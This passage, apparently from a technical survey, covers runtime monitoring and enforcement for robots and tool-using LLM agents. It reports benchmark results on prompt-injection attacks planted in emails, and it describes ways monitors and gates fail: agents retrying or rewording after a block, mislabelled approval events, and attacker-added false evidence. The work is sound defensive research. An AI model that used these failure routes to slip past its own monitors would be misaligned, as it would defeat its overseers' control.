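A call at exactly 4:00 is still in time, so the monitor must process every event with that timestamp before it reports a violation. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) uses the same kind of countdown for traffic laws, but its published version has one waiting state too many, so with a one-second clock it would accept a call at 4:01. The error hardly matters in the paper's driving tests, where each step lasts a tenth of a second.

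The full rule needs a second countdown for the one-minute ban on calling after a refusal. If the user falls again while a countdown is running, the monitor keeps the earlier deadline for calling and the later end time for the ban, since these are the stricter limits.

The monitor also needs its own clock. Bollig points out that a purely event-driven machine changes state only when it reads a new event, so it cannot react when no events arrive. If a user falls at midnight and nothing else happens until a reminder at 8 a.m., such a monitor would not report the missed deadline until that reminder. A timeout at 4:00 or a regular tick solves this.

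The standing rule covers every fall, so its verdict stays undecided even after the robot has answered a thousand falls in time, because the robot could still miss the next one. After one late call, a monitor for the standing rule would report "violated" permanently and provide no information about later falls. Engineers therefore usually want a separate verdict for each fall.

*Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) describes monitors that also divide "undecided" into two provisional verdicts, "presumably true" and "presumably false". For the standing rule, the verdict would be "presumably true" when no call is due and "presumably false" while the robot still has to make one. A provisional verdict can change at any moment, so it guarantees nothing about the future.

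### Properties that never receive a verdict

In Bollig's definition, a property is monitorable if every finite record has some continuation that produces a final verdict. All safety properties are monitorable, and so are all co-safety properties. Whenever a trace satisfies a co-safety property, a finite record of the trace is enough to confirm it. An example is "the robot eventually calls for help", which a single call satisfies.

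Monitorability only means that a verdict remains possible. If the robot never calls, the monitor for "eventually calls" stays undecided for ever.

Other properties, such as the requirement that every request eventually be acknowledged, can never receive a verdict. *Decentralized Runtime Verification for LTL Properties Using Global Clock* (2019) gives the example of a drone that must reach its destination and leave it again infinitely often.

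For some properties, a monitor can lose the ability to reach a verdict partway through a run. One example is "the robot greets the user at the next step, or it returns to its dock infinitely often". A greeting at the next step satisfies the property at once. Without one, the property holds only if the robot returns to its dock infinitely often, and no later event can settle that. Bollig calls such a record "ugly", because the monitor will output "undecided" from then on. Engineers can check before deployment whether a property allows such records and, if it does, rewrite it.

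A model of the system can let a monitor reach more verdicts by ruling out some continuations. In one of Bollig's examples, the monitor cannot see an error directly, but it can determine whether the error occurred because the system later shows either a recovery signal or a success signal. The verdict would be wrong if the real system could fail without showing the recovery signal.

### Measuring the margin

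A yes-or-no verdict treats a robot that stays a centimetre outside a limit the same as one that stays a metre outside it. Signal temporal logic applies to quantities that vary over time, such as distance and speed, and it can report by how much the robot keeps a limit. This margin, called robustness and written ρ, follows a few rules:

> ρ(s ≥ c) = s − c
>
> ρ(□φ) = the lowest value of ρ(φ) during the period
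>
> ρ(◇φ) = the highest value of ρ(φ) during the period
>
> ρ(φ ∧ ψ) = the smaller of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ)

Suppose a robot arm must stay at least 0.5 m from the user's face while it works. If the closest it comes is 0.62 m, the margin is 0.12 m. If the closest it comes is 0.45 m, the margin is −0.05 m, and the minus sign indicates a violation. A shrinking margin can serve as a warning before the robot breaks the rule.

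Margins become hard to interpret when a rule combines different quantities. If the arm has 0.12 m of distance and 0.15 m/s of speed to spare, the combined margin is the smaller number, 0.12, which comes from the distance. If distance is measured in centimetres instead, its margin becomes 12, so the combined margin is 0.15 and comes from the speed. Wang and Wei make this objection to REDriver, an earlier monitor for driverless cars that issues a warning when the margin falls below a threshold. Engineers can divide each margin by a typical value for that quantity, but they then have to decide how many centimetres should count the same as one metre per second.

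### Tracking who consented

The rules so far treat events as simple labels. If a software assistant needs a customer's consent before it exports her data, a monitor that records only "consent" would accept one customer's consent for another customer's data. First-order temporal logic avoids this by adding variables. With ◆ for "at some earlier moment, or now", the rule is

> □ ∀c (export(c) → ◆≤24h consent(c))

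Suppose a rule allows a customer's data to be exported only if that customer has consented within the last 24 hours. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, checked a rule of this form with MonPoly, an established monitor for first-order temporal logic. In their test log, the customer consents at hour 0, so an export at hour 12 is allowed and one at hour 48 is a violation. The customer consents again at hour 50, so an export at hour 60 is allowed.

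The monitor has to store who consented and when, but it can delete each record after 24 hours. Because the condition refers only to the past, the monitor can reach a verdict on each export immediately.

### Estimating the chance of a violation

Probabilistic monitoring estimates how likely an agent is to violate a rule from its current state, so that it can warn before the violation. Wang and Wei's monitor learns a Markov chain from recorded runs and combines it with the countdown for the rule. It warns when the probability of staying safe falls below a threshold θ. In one example, a household agent plans to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The estimated probability of staying safe is 0.86, below the threshold of 0.9, so the monitor adds a warning to the agent's prompt.

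They tested the monitor on seven driving scenarios that ended in a violation, and on safe runs to count false alarms:

| Threshold θ | Warning time before the violation | Safe runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 to 15.84 seconds | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 to 23.02 seconds | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 to 38.66 seconds | 100% |

The longest warning is not very meaningful, because a monitor that gives a false alarm on every safe run doesn't distinguish dangerous from safe driving. At the threshold that produced no false alarms, the monitor warned less than a second ahead in three of the seven scenarios.

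The comparison with REDriver is also inconclusive. At its strictest threshold, REDriver warned earlier in three scenarios, Wang and Wei's monitor at θ = 0.3 warned earlier in two, and they tied in the other two. Wang and Wei don't report REDriver's false alarms.

In simulated household tasks, warnings at θ = 0.9 reduced unsafe behaviour from 40.6 to 14.1 per cent, while task completion fell from 59.4 to 47.7 per cent. These results are useful but have no certified error bound. Wang and Wei learned each chain from 30 runs. For driving, they calculate that estimating the probability to within 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence would take 185 to 1,016 runs.

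More runs would not correct the risk estimate if the state leaves out information that affects the risk. In the stove example, the state records whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen and whether it has been away for longer than the ten-minute limit. An agent that has been away for one minute is therefore in the same state as one that has been away for nine, and has the same estimated risk. Adding a countdown to the state, as in the traffic rules, would fix this.

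*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) proposes learning the model while the agent works. The system converts the agent's inputs and outputs into events, uses them to update a Markov decision process, and passes this to a probabilistic model checker. Koohestani applied it to an agent that repairs software. In the learned model, for example, the agent might search the code 75 per cent of the time after forming a hypothesis and look for similar function calls the other 25 per cent. The checker can then estimate the chance of a successful repair or the number of steps left. The system is a proof of concept, with states defined by hand and no results on how well it detects failures. A model learned during use also has little data at the start, when users may be least familiar with the agent.

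### Monitoring recorded agents

Kekatos and colleagues tested MonPoly on recorded runs of language-model agents, without running the agents again. They wrote five general rules, each of which requires an approval before a risky type of action: deleting something, disabling a protection, committing money, sending data out or changing a device's settings. They applied these rules to three public collections:

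| Collection | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, where attackers plant instructions in emails and other content | 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| STAC, where a chain of harmless-looking steps ends in a harmful one | 347 of 483 (71.8%) | None in the collection |
| R-Judge, a set of agent records labelled safe or unsafe | 71 of 301 (23.6%) | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

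The AgentDojo figures are for GPT-4o only. The low rate on R-Judge is unsurprising because many of its unsafe records involve misinformation or bad advice, which rules about the order of actions cannot detect.

The 70 per cent figure is little evidence for temporal logic itself, because AgentDojo's runs contain no approvals and the monitor therefore flagged every risky type of action. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of keywords would have given the same result. In the banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4 per cent of successful attacks but also 79.2 per cent of harmless runs, because the tasks themselves involve paying people. Any alarm during an attacked run counted as a detection, so some detections may have been alarms about the user's own legitimate payments.

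A more specific rule, which made better use of the logic, flagged a transfer only if the payee had not appeared as a sender or recipient in earlier account data. It would allow a transfer to a supplier who had been paid before but flag one to an account number that appeared only in the text of an email. Compared with the general rule about money, this reduced alarms on harmless banking runs from 11 of 25 to 6 of 25, but detection also fell from 79.2 to 70.0 per cent. Across all the models in AgentDojo, the change removed 75 false alarms from 700 harmless banking runs.

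The approvals are missing partly because of how the benchmarks work. In AgentDojo, the user sends one message and the agent does the rest, so the user has no chance to approve anything. Kekatos and colleagues compared this with τ-bench, a collection of customer-service conversations in which the agent is supposed to ask before making changes. In 52.5 per cent of its 1,980 runs, the user gave permission before the change. τ-bench contains no attacks, so it cannot be used to measure how many attacks the rules would catch.

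None of the three attack collections records event times either, so the researchers had to write their own logs to test rules with time limits, such as the 24-hour consent rule. Those tests show that MonPoly handles time correctly, but they don't measure how often real agents act on expired consent.

### Monitoring conversations

A monitor can check a conversation in the same way if each message can be turned into an event. *RV4Chatbot* (Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando, 2024) does this for chatbots that sort each user message into one of a fixed set of intents. The monitor receives the user's intent, with details such as coordinates, and the action the chatbot chose.

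One example is a chatbot that helps users arrange robots on a simulated factory floor. One rule forbids adding an object in a position that is already taken, so "Add a robot at (3, 5)" may be acceptable at the start of a conversation but violate the rule ten messages later. The published rule doesn't account for removals, so it would also reject a new robot in a position the user had just cleared. In a 12-message test conversation, the monitor added no noticeable delay.

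Gatti and colleagues leave chatbots that generate their own replies to future work. Such chatbots may have no fixed list of intents, so another component would first have to decide whether a message like "fine, whatever" counts as approval.

### A correct verdict about the wrong facts

All of these monitors depend on a component that converts sensor readings or text into events. A correct monitor determines whether the extracted events satisfy the specification. Its verdict is right about what actually happened only if the extraction preserved everything that matters to the specification.

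Suppose a user falls and says "don't call anyone", but the speech recogniser picks up a voice on television and reports that she assented. The robot calls an ambulance 20 seconds later. The monitor reports that the robot did its duty because it called within four minutes. That verdict would be correct if the user had assented, but she refused, so the robot should have waited at least a minute.

An error of this kind affected the AgentDojo results. Kekatos and colleagues identified approvals by searching the names of the agent's tools for certain strings, including "ack" for "acknowledge". The word "slack" also contains "ack", so the monitor received a false approval whenever an agent added someone to a Slack workspace or removed someone from one. This happened 595 times, and each time it kept the rules from reporting violations for the rest of the run. Correcting the error raised detection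 in the Slack tasks from 40.3 to 63.9 per cent, without any change to MonPoly.

Using several monitors would not have revealed the mistake. On STAC, four monitors, one of which uses an algorithm with a machine-checked proof, flagged exactly the same 347 runs. Their agreement is good evidence that they evaluated the rules correctly, but they all read the same list of events, so it is not evidence that the list was right. Kekatos and colleagues checked their keyword method against 54 hand-labelled tool names, and it was right for 47.

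Events are harder to extract from ordinary language. In STAC, a search of tool names found approvals in 6 runs, while a loose keyword search of the users' messages found them in 70 and a stricter one in 39. Only three runs had an approval before the harmful step, when it could have affected the outcome. An attacker who can add text to the record can also mislead the monitor with false evidence.

A confidence threshold helps only to a limited extent. One rule in Gatti and colleagues' chatbot requires the intent classifier's confidence to exceed 60 per cent for every message. This catches some doubtful cases, but a classifier can assign high confidence to the wrong intent, and their monitor doesn't check whether the intent is correct.

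Missing and late events cause different problems. If the fall detector misses a fall, the countdown never starts, and engineers can't correct for the error because the fall left no record. Suppose the detector catches 95 per cent of falls, and the robot calls in time for 90 per cent of those. The monitor's records show 90 per cent compliance, but only 85.5 per cent of people who fell got a call in time. Late events are recorded, but with the wrong time. If the detector takes 20 seconds to confirm a fall and uses the time of confirmation as the timestamp, a call recorded at 4 minutes comes 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the fall. Engineers can correct for a known delay like this by shortening the deadline.

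When the extractor cannot determine which of two events occurred, it can pass both possibilities to the monitor. Under Bollig's definition for monitors with incomplete information, the monitor gives a final verdict only if that verdict holds for every run that fits the observations. If the recogniser cannot determine whether the user agreed, a call after 20 seconds is allowed in one possible run and forbidden in the other, so the monitor gives no final verdict and a person can review the recording. This works only if the extractor reports its uncertainty.

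A second source of events can catch some of the remaining errors. A pressure mat might register a fall that the camera missed, and a bank's own record might show that the customer never approved a payment. The two sources have to be separate, like the sensors used by a car's planner and checker.

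## What an enforcer can guarantee and what it costs

An enforcer can stop an unauthorised payment that a monitor would only report, but some specifications are unenforceable even when the enforcer reads every event correctly. Others depend on a judge, a fallible classifier that decides questions such as whether an email contains private data, so the guarantee for them is only probabilistic.

### Halting, holding back and releasing

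*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies enforcers that watch a program step by step and terminate it when its next step would break the policy. One example policy forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The enforcer for this policy has two states, "no file read" and "file read". Reading a file moves it to the second state, which has no transition for sending, so the enforcer terminates the program if it then tries to send a message.

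Such enforcers can enforce only safety properties. An enforcer observes a single run and has no information about what the program would do next, so it can stop the run only when the finite record so far is already unacceptable. It cannot enforce "whoever pays is eventually served" because the service could always come later. It can prevent a seller from doing anything except serve a customer who has paid, but the seller can still comply by doing nothing.

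Some policies depend on more than a single run. Whether a program leaks a secret, for example, depends on what it would have done if the secret had been different, which a record of one run can't show. Enforcers meant to prevent leaks therefore enforce a stricter policy, such as a ban on sending messages after reading a file. This ban keeps the file's contents from leaking, but it also blocks messages unrelated to the file. In the extreme case, an enforcer can satisfy any safety policy by stopping everything.

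Theorists therefore ask that an enforcer be sound, meaning it lets no violating run through, and transparent, meaning it leaves every compliant run unchanged.

Edit automata are more powerful enforcers that can suppress an agent's actions and insert others. Suppose a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. An edit automaton can enforce this rule, even though it is not a safety property, by holding back each payment until its confirmation arrives. This works only if the payment can wait and the enforcer can make it later on the agent's behalf.

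### Gates and irreversible actions

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, a single-author preprint from July, asks what remains possible when actions cannot be undone. The example is an assistant that sends email and transfers money for a user under three policies:

- **Private data:** never email personal data to a recipient who is not on the approved list.
- **Spending cap:** never let the day's transfers to any one recipient exceed a fixed total.
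- **Revoked access:** send nothing after the user has revoked access.

A gate decides on each action before it happens and cannot undo an action it has allowed. Ray's first theorem is that a gate can enforce a policy soundly and transparently if and only if the policy is a safety property and the gate has the right kind of memory to recognise which finite records are still acceptable. The theorem assumes that the gate gets correct answers to any yes-or-no questions in the policy.

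The "if" direction holds because the gate can track the record and block any action that would make it unacceptable. Every violation of a safety property occurs at a particular step, so blocking that step prevents the violation. The blocked action has no outside effect, so the record remains acceptable. A compliant run contains no such step, so the gate never interferes with it.

For the other direction, suppose that a policy is not a safety property. Then some infinite run violates it, although every finite prefix of that run has a compliant continuation. At each step, the assistant might be on one of those compliant continuations, so a transparent gate has to allow the step. The gate therefore allows the entire violating run, so it is not sound. The memory requirement follows because the gate is itself a recogniser of the acceptable records, which are exactly those on which it never intervenes.

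To enforce the spending cap, a gate must keep a running total for each recipient each day. With a cap of £500, a gate that has allowed £300 to a plumber refuses a further £250 but allows £200. To enforce revoked access, it needs only a single yes-or-no value. A gate can enforce both policies exactly if its clock is reliable. But it enforces only the policy as written, and the cap permits a £500 transfer to the plumber just before midnight and another just after, or ten transfers of £500 to ten different people.

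No gate can enforce "every payment is eventually confirmed" in this sense, because it has to decide on the first payment immediately. If it allows the payment, the money is gone and the confirmation may never come. If it refuses, it interferes with a run in which the confirmation would have followed. Replacing the payment with another action also changes that compliant run. The theorem rules out only gates that are sound and also leave compliant runs alone; a gate that refused all payments would still be sound. Engineers can often avoid the problem by requiring the confirmation first. "No payment without a prior confirmation" is a safety property, and a gate can enforce it with a short list of confirmed payments.

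Ray also examines whether a tool can determine in advance if a policy ever forbids anything, a basic check for mistakes in a rule set. No algorithm can do this for every policy if the policy language allows two counters that can go down as well as up and be tested for zero. A cap that credits refunds would need a counter that can go down. An algorithm can do the check for a restricted language whose counters only go up, though it may be slow. This language can still express spending caps, quotas and revoked access. A gate can enforce policies in the richer language one action at a time, even though no tool can check all of them in advance.

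All these results assume that every relevant action passes through the enforcer. Schneider warns that a system may have many ways to send a message, some well hidden, and that a rule about sending must cover them all. If the assistant can also send email by running a script, checking only its email tool does not enforce the policy on private data.

### Required actions and deadlines

Adding a deadline to "the robot calls for help" makes it a safety property, but a gate still cannot enforce it. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes events an enforcer can prevent from those it can only observe. Clock ticks can only be observed, so the gate cannot stop the deadline from passing.

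Basin and colleagues compare two policies. One forbids logging in for three time units after a failure. The enforcer can count ticks after the failure and block any login that comes too early, so this policy is enforceable. The other requires a delivery within three time units of a request. After three ticks without a delivery, the enforcer must still accept the run, because the delivery could come before the next tick. The fourth tick violates the policy, but the enforcer cannot prevent a tick, so this policy is not enforceable. In general, they require that an enforcer be able to trace each violation to an event it could have prevented.

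The rules for the ALMI robot divide in the same way. A gate can enforce the one-minute ban on calling after a responsive user refuses help, but it can't make the robot call within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Schneider observes that a limit in program steps would be enforceable, unlike one in seconds, because the enforcer can stop the program before it takes too many steps. But if the enforcer stops the robot after a smoke alarm, the robot still won't call for help in time.

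*Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) builds this distinction into a policy language for operating systems. Its checker sorts policies by whether a violation comes from an event the enforcer controls, an event it can only observe, or an expired deadline. It accepts "deny" or "kill" as the response only for the first kind, but allows alerts for all three. An engineer who tries to enforce a deadline by blocking therefore gets an error before the system runs.

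To guarantee that a deadline is met, an enforcer has to be able to act without waiting for the agent. *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement* (Hublet, Lima and colleagues, 2025) describes enforcers that can issue commands at any time, including at a clock tick when the agent has done nothing. The engineer lists which events the enforcer can suppress and which it can cause. If it can place an emergency call, it can wait until shortly before the deadline and then call if the agent hasn't. The guarantee then depends on the telephone working and on the enforcer leaving enough time for the call to connect.

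Adding actions also makes enforcers harder to combine. Enforcers that only halt a program can run together and still enforce all their policies, because stopping a run never breaks a safety property. An enforcer that places calls may clash with one that suppresses them. Suppose the smoke alarm sounds, and the first enforcer delays the call until its two-minute deadline is near. After 90 seconds, the user falls and refuses help. The deadline then arrives during the one-minute ban, so the second enforcer suppresses the call. Calling as soon as the alarm sounded would have satisfied both rules.

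### Shields

Blocking an email leaves the world unchanged, so a gate can check each action separately. In a physical system, doing nothing can cause a violation. A car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge, so its enforcer has to plan ahead.

A shield is an enforcer that engineers compute in advance from a specification and a model of the environment. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, developed shields for agents that learn by trial and error. The construction has four steps:

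1. A tool translates the temporal-logic specification into an automaton that tracks whether the run is still safe.
2. Engineers describe, in coarse terms, everything the environment might do after each action.
3. The tool combines the two into a game. In each round, the environment chooses what happens and the agent chooses an action, and the agent loses if it ever breaks the specification.
4. The tool finds the winning region W, the set of states from which the agent can avoid losing forever, whatever the environment does.

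The tool can find W by starting with all the safe states and repeatedly removing any state where the environment has a move that leaves the agent with no action leading back into the set. While the agent runs, the shield allows an action only if

> next state(current state, observation, action) ∈ W

The shield can either give the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from or replace the agent's choice when it is unsafe. An agent trained with the second kind of shield may still prefer unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

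In one example, the agent controls the inlet valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in one to two litres a second, and up to one litre a second flows out. After each change, the valve must keep its setting for three seconds, so opening it could add up to six litres before the agent can close it. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, even though the tank is not yet full.

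Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if some environment that fits the model could then make a violation unavoidable. Both this result and the safety guarantee depend on the model. If the real inflow reached three litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres could fill the tank to 102 litres. The construction counts any behaviour outside the model as a win for the agent, because the shield only has to work in environments that match the model.

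A strict shield is of little use when every action carries some risk, because the winning region may be empty. Probabilistic shields, which Ray credits to Jansen and colleagues (2020), use a Markov decision process as the model. For each action, a model checker calculates the lowest achievable probability of a violation within a set number of steps. The shield then blocks actions that are much riskier than the safest one available. Suppose a robot in a corridor can wait, at a risk of 0.1 per cent, move slowly at 0.3 per cent or move fast at 4 per cent. If the shield allows up to five times the lowest risk, it blocks only the fast option. A relative limit always leaves the robot at least one action, whereas a fixed limit of 0.05 per cent would block all three. The drawback is that the shield may allow a high-risk action when the others are no better.

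### When the judge makes mistakes

The assistant's policy on private data is a safety property, but no counter or flag can determine whether an email contains personal data. The gate therefore needs a judge to score each proposed action, and it blocks the action if the score reaches a threshold. The gate can still let a violating action through (a miss) or stop a permitted one (a false block). Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false blocks.

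Ray illustrates this with a synthetic judge. Its scores follow two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for permitted actions and on 2.5 for violating ones. The trade-off works out as follows:

| Threshold | Violations missed | Permitted actions blocked | Chance of at least one miss in 50 violating proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.22 | 10% | 11% | 99.5% |
| 0.86 | 5% | 20% | 92% |
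| 0.17 | 1% | 43% | 39% |
| −0.59 | 0.1% | 72% | 5% |

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, implies that no rule using only this score can achieve fewer false blocks at the same miss rate. To improve on the table, engineers need a judge that separates the two groups better or has more information, such as the earlier conversation.

The last column shows how small error rates accumulate. If the gate misses each violating proposal with probability b, and misses are independent, the probability that at least one of H violating proposals gets through is

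> 1 − (1 − b)ᴴ

With b = 0.01 and H = 50, this is about 0.39. A judge that catches 99 per cent of violations therefore misses at least one in about two out of five episodes (runs of the assistant on a task) if all 50 proposals in each episode violate the policy. That assumption is pessimistic, and if only 2 per cent of proposals violate the policy, the risk over 50 proposals falls to about 1 per cent.

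Shared errors reduce the risk here, because a single miss is enough to cause harm. They made things worse in the repeated checks on a fallen person, where a single success was enough. If the assistant proposes the same email 50 times and the judge always gives it the same score, the risk stays at 1 per cent. Without any assumption about dependence, the risk could be as high as 50 per cent, the sum of the individual risks. An assistant that rewords the email after each refusal gives the judge new chances to make a mistake.

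Adding a second judge and blocking whenever either one objects can catch more violations, but it can also block more permitted actions. Suppose each judge misses 10 per cent of violations and falsely blocks 5 per cent of permitted actions. Depending on how their errors overlap, the pair misses between 0 and 10 per cent of violations and falsely blocks between 5 and 10 per cent of permitted actions.

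### Calibrating the threshold

Conformal calibration chooses a threshold from data, without assuming that the scores follow any particular curve. Engineers collect n examples of violating actions, have the judge score them and sort the scores from lowest to highest. To keep the risk per episode below δ over H proposals, they set the threshold at the k-th lowest score, where

> k = (n + 1)δ/H, rounded down

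The method assumes that the next violation's score, when ranked with the n example scores, is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places. The gate misses the violation only if its score falls below the k-th lowest example score, which happens with probability at most k/(n + 1), and so at most δ/H. Over H proposals, the probability of missing at least one violation is therefore at most δ, even if the errors are dependent.

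If k rounds down to zero, no example is low enough to serve as the threshold, and the gate blocks everything. This happens whenever n + 1 is smaller than H/δ. For a risk of 5 per cent, engineers need at least 19 examples if an episode has one proposal, 399 if it has 20 and 999 if it has 50. They can avoid the factor H by calibrating on complete episodes, but those episodes must resemble the ones the assistant will encounter in use.

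A gate can satisfy its certificate by blocking everything. Ray encountered this when testing 23 judges on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, the benchmark of planted instructions. Only 35 were violations, and each calibration used about half of those. At a target of 5 per cent, the method made every judge block everything. At 10 per cent, the threshold was the lowest score among the violations in the sample, so a single violation that the judge mistook for harmless could lower it. With Gemma-2-9B, a mid-sized open model, as the judge, the gate missed 1 per cent of violations and blocked 78 per cent of permitted instructions.

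False blocking was much lower on an easier set of 60 labelled actions. At the same 10 per cent target, a judge with 7 billion parameters blocked 3 per cent of permitted actions, and one with 3 billion blocked 58 per cent. A judge with half a billion parameters, whose accuracy was close to guessing, blocked every permitted action. All three met the target, so the certificate alone isn't enough to tell whether a gate is usable.

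A judge with a general reputation for safety can still miss many violations. Llama Guard 3, a classifier built to detect harmful content, caught 85 per cent of the violations in the easier set but only 54 per cent of those from AgentDojo. Its false-block rate was about 10 per cent in both. An instruction to forward a file or pay a bill may contain nothing harmful and be a violation only because the wrong person gave it.

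The certificate is also an average over possible calibration samples and over all episodes. An unlucky sample can produce a worse gate, and one user's emails may be harder to judge than most. Deliberately altered input can also raise the miss rate above the calibrated level.

### What the agent does after a block

Ray also ran an assistant with a gate in place, instead of scoring fixed instructions. The assistant, a 7-billion-parameter model, worked through 949 AgentDojo episodes that contained planted instructions, once without a gate and once with each of two gates:

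| Gate | Successful attacks | Tool calls blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 of 949 (4.7%) | 0% | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge, threshold 0.7 | 30 of 949 (3.2%) | 12% | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge, threshold 0.5 | 4 of 949 (0.4%) | 78% | 18.0% |

The stricter gate prevented most attacks, but much of its effect may come from how often it blocked calls. A gate that blocked 78 per cent of calls at random would leave about 10 of the 45 attacks if each needed one call, and about two if each needed two. The judge was poor at recognising who had authorised an action. Ray showed it 123 pairs of identical tool calls, with one call in each pair requested by the user and the other by untrusted content. It gave the unauthorised call a higher score in only 15 pairs and scored both calls equally in the other 108. The larger judge scored the unauthorised call higher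 in 116 pairs, but its gate did not reduce attacks by a statistically significant amount.

In the 560 episodes set in an office workspace, no attack succeeded even without a gate, yet the stricter gate blocked 85 per cent of calls and task completion fell from 26.4 to 16.3 per cent. In the banking episodes, it blocked 91 per cent of calls, but completion fell only from 38.2 to 37.5 per cent. The share of blocked calls is therefore a poor guide to how much task completion falls.

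Some attacks succeeded only because of the gate. In a second run of 389 paired episodes, 34 attacks succeeded only without the stricter gate and five succeeded only with it. For the lighter gate, 29 succeeded only without it and 22 only with it. Blocking an action changes what the assistant sees next. The assistant may receive an error, try a different tool or return to the planted text for another idea, so its later proposals differ from those it would otherwise have made.

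A small model from the same paper shows how much this can matter. The judge gives 40 per cent of first proposals a high score, and 80 per cent of these are violations. The rest get a low score, and 20 per cent of them are violations. If the gate blocks only high scores, the violations it misses among first proposals amount to

> 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12

An engineer who tested the gate on recorded proposals would report a risk of 12 per cent, down from 44 per cent without it. In the model, however, the assistant tries again after a block. Its second proposal always gets a low score, but after a blocked high score it is a violation 60 per cent of the time. The gate lets it through, and the actual risk is

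> 0.12 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.36

Recordings made without a gate don't contain these second attempts. Ray proves that two assistants can behave identically and score the same without a gate, yet respond differently to a block, with one stopping and the other proposing a new violation. Engineers can tell them apart only by running them with the gate.

A gate can block fewer permitted proposals at the same risk if it uses the scores of proposals it has already blocked. In the two-step model, a retry after a blocked low-scoring proposal is a violation only 2 per cent of the time, although it has the same score as a retry after a blocked high-scoring one. A gate that uses this history can keep the risk at 5 per cent while blocking an average of 0.55 permitted proposals per episode. A gate that uses only the current score and the step number has to block an average of 0.86.

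## Enforcing norms on an assistive robot

Many rules for a care robot require it to act, for example by reminding a patient to eat or calling a nurse, so they can't be enforced only by blocking actions, as a gate on payments does. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* presents SLEEC@run.time, an enforcer for such rules, and tries it on the humanoid robot for patients with diabetes. Each patient wears a smartwatch that sends the robot heart rate, activity and glucose readings, and the robot uses its camera to count exercise repetitions. Nine rules cover training sessions, meals and requests for medical data.

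### From sensor readings to actions

SLEEC@run.time runs alongside the robot's ordinary software and repeats three steps:

1. A monitor turns sensor readings into the conditions that the rules mention. A room temperature of 26 °C or more, for example, becomes "the room is too warm".
2. A rule engine runs an executable model of the rules on these conditions. It returns the obligations that apply, with any delay or deadline.
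3. An executor translates each obligation into tasks. The robot's own planner carries them out ahead of whatever it had planned.

For instance, if a patient is asleep at mealtime, the rule model may select "gently wake the user within five minutes, otherwise alert the nurse". The robot's software then plans how to reach the bed and what to say.

The rule model is an abstract state machine, a program made of "if condition then update" rules that take effect together in each step. The model runs directly on the system, so no programmer has to rewrite the rules as robot code and risk changing their meaning. Engineers can also state conditions that must always hold, such as never ordering the robot to open and close the door in the same step.

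SLEEC@run.time issues obligations based on the situation, whereas a gate inspects each action that the robot proposes. Its guarantee therefore depends on the robot carrying out those obligations. The robot can switch tasks safely only from a stable state, so if it is holding a tray, it may have to put it down before it fetches help. The paper sets no limit on this delay. In the flawed ALMI design, the robot called for help too late if it finished its errand first.

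### Three regions of states

The paper divides the robot's states into three regions:

| Region | Definition |
|---|---|
| Ethics-respectful | No rule is triggered, and the rule set is complete |
| Ethics-critical | At least one rule is triggered, and corrective actions can bring the robot back to the respectful region |
| Ethics-disregarding | The robot's behaviour is unacceptable and it has no way back, because it has no rules, its rules are incomplete or it fails to carry out an obligation |

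A system is "ethics enforceable" if, after any change of state, some set of obligations leads it back to the respectful region.

The software can only check triggers, although names such as "critical region" suggest moral judgements. A patient who is ready to train triggers the rule that tells the robot to greet him and start the session, so the robot enters the critical region even though nothing is wrong. A patient who faints triggers nothing if no rule covers fainting, which is why the definition requires a complete rule set.

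The robot's return to the respectful region may also depend on other people. When a patient is injured during exercise, the robot meets its obligation by suspending the session and alerting a nurse. The patient is still injured, however, so the condition that triggered the rule still holds. The robot returns to the respectful region only if the nurse comes and deals with the injury.

### Testing the rules and the enforcer

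Four academic experts reviewed the rules in separate interviews. They generally found them correct but suggested changes, including a new rule for patients who complain of tiredness while exercising. The developers revised the rules between interviews, and the last expert proposed only minor adjustments. All four worked in fields related to computer science and had published on SLEEC methods, so they were well placed to judge how the rules were written, but a diabetes nurse or a patient might have found different gaps.

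For the main test, the developers generated 750 cases with random values for the conditions, simulated the robot's perception, and compared the obligations the enforcer selected with the expected ones. The two matched in every case. Because the developers derived the expected obligations from the rules' own semantics, this is good evidence that the enforcer executes the rules faithfully, but the test could not show whether a rule was harmful.

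The rule for starting a training session shows how this could happen. In paraphrase, the published version is:

When the user is ready, the robot should greet them and start the session. If the user cares about privacy, the robot should also close the door, unless the room is too warm, in which case it should ask whether the door may stay open. If it has not yet asked this, however, it should do nothing.

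Suppose a patient who values privacy is ready to train in a warm room. The robot hasn't asked for permission yet, so the last exception applies and it does nothing, because it would ask only if it had already asked. Two further rules cover the patient's answer, but they never apply because the robot never asks. The writers probably meant the last exception to stop the robot from asking twice. Three of the four experts contributed to this group of rules.

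If the executable model contains the same clause, the tests would count doing nothing as correct. They would also miss that the robot is stuck, because each case sets the conditions afresh, so "permission asked" can be true in a random test even if the robot could never have asked. Tests that follow a whole session from the patient's arrival would be more likely to expose the problem.

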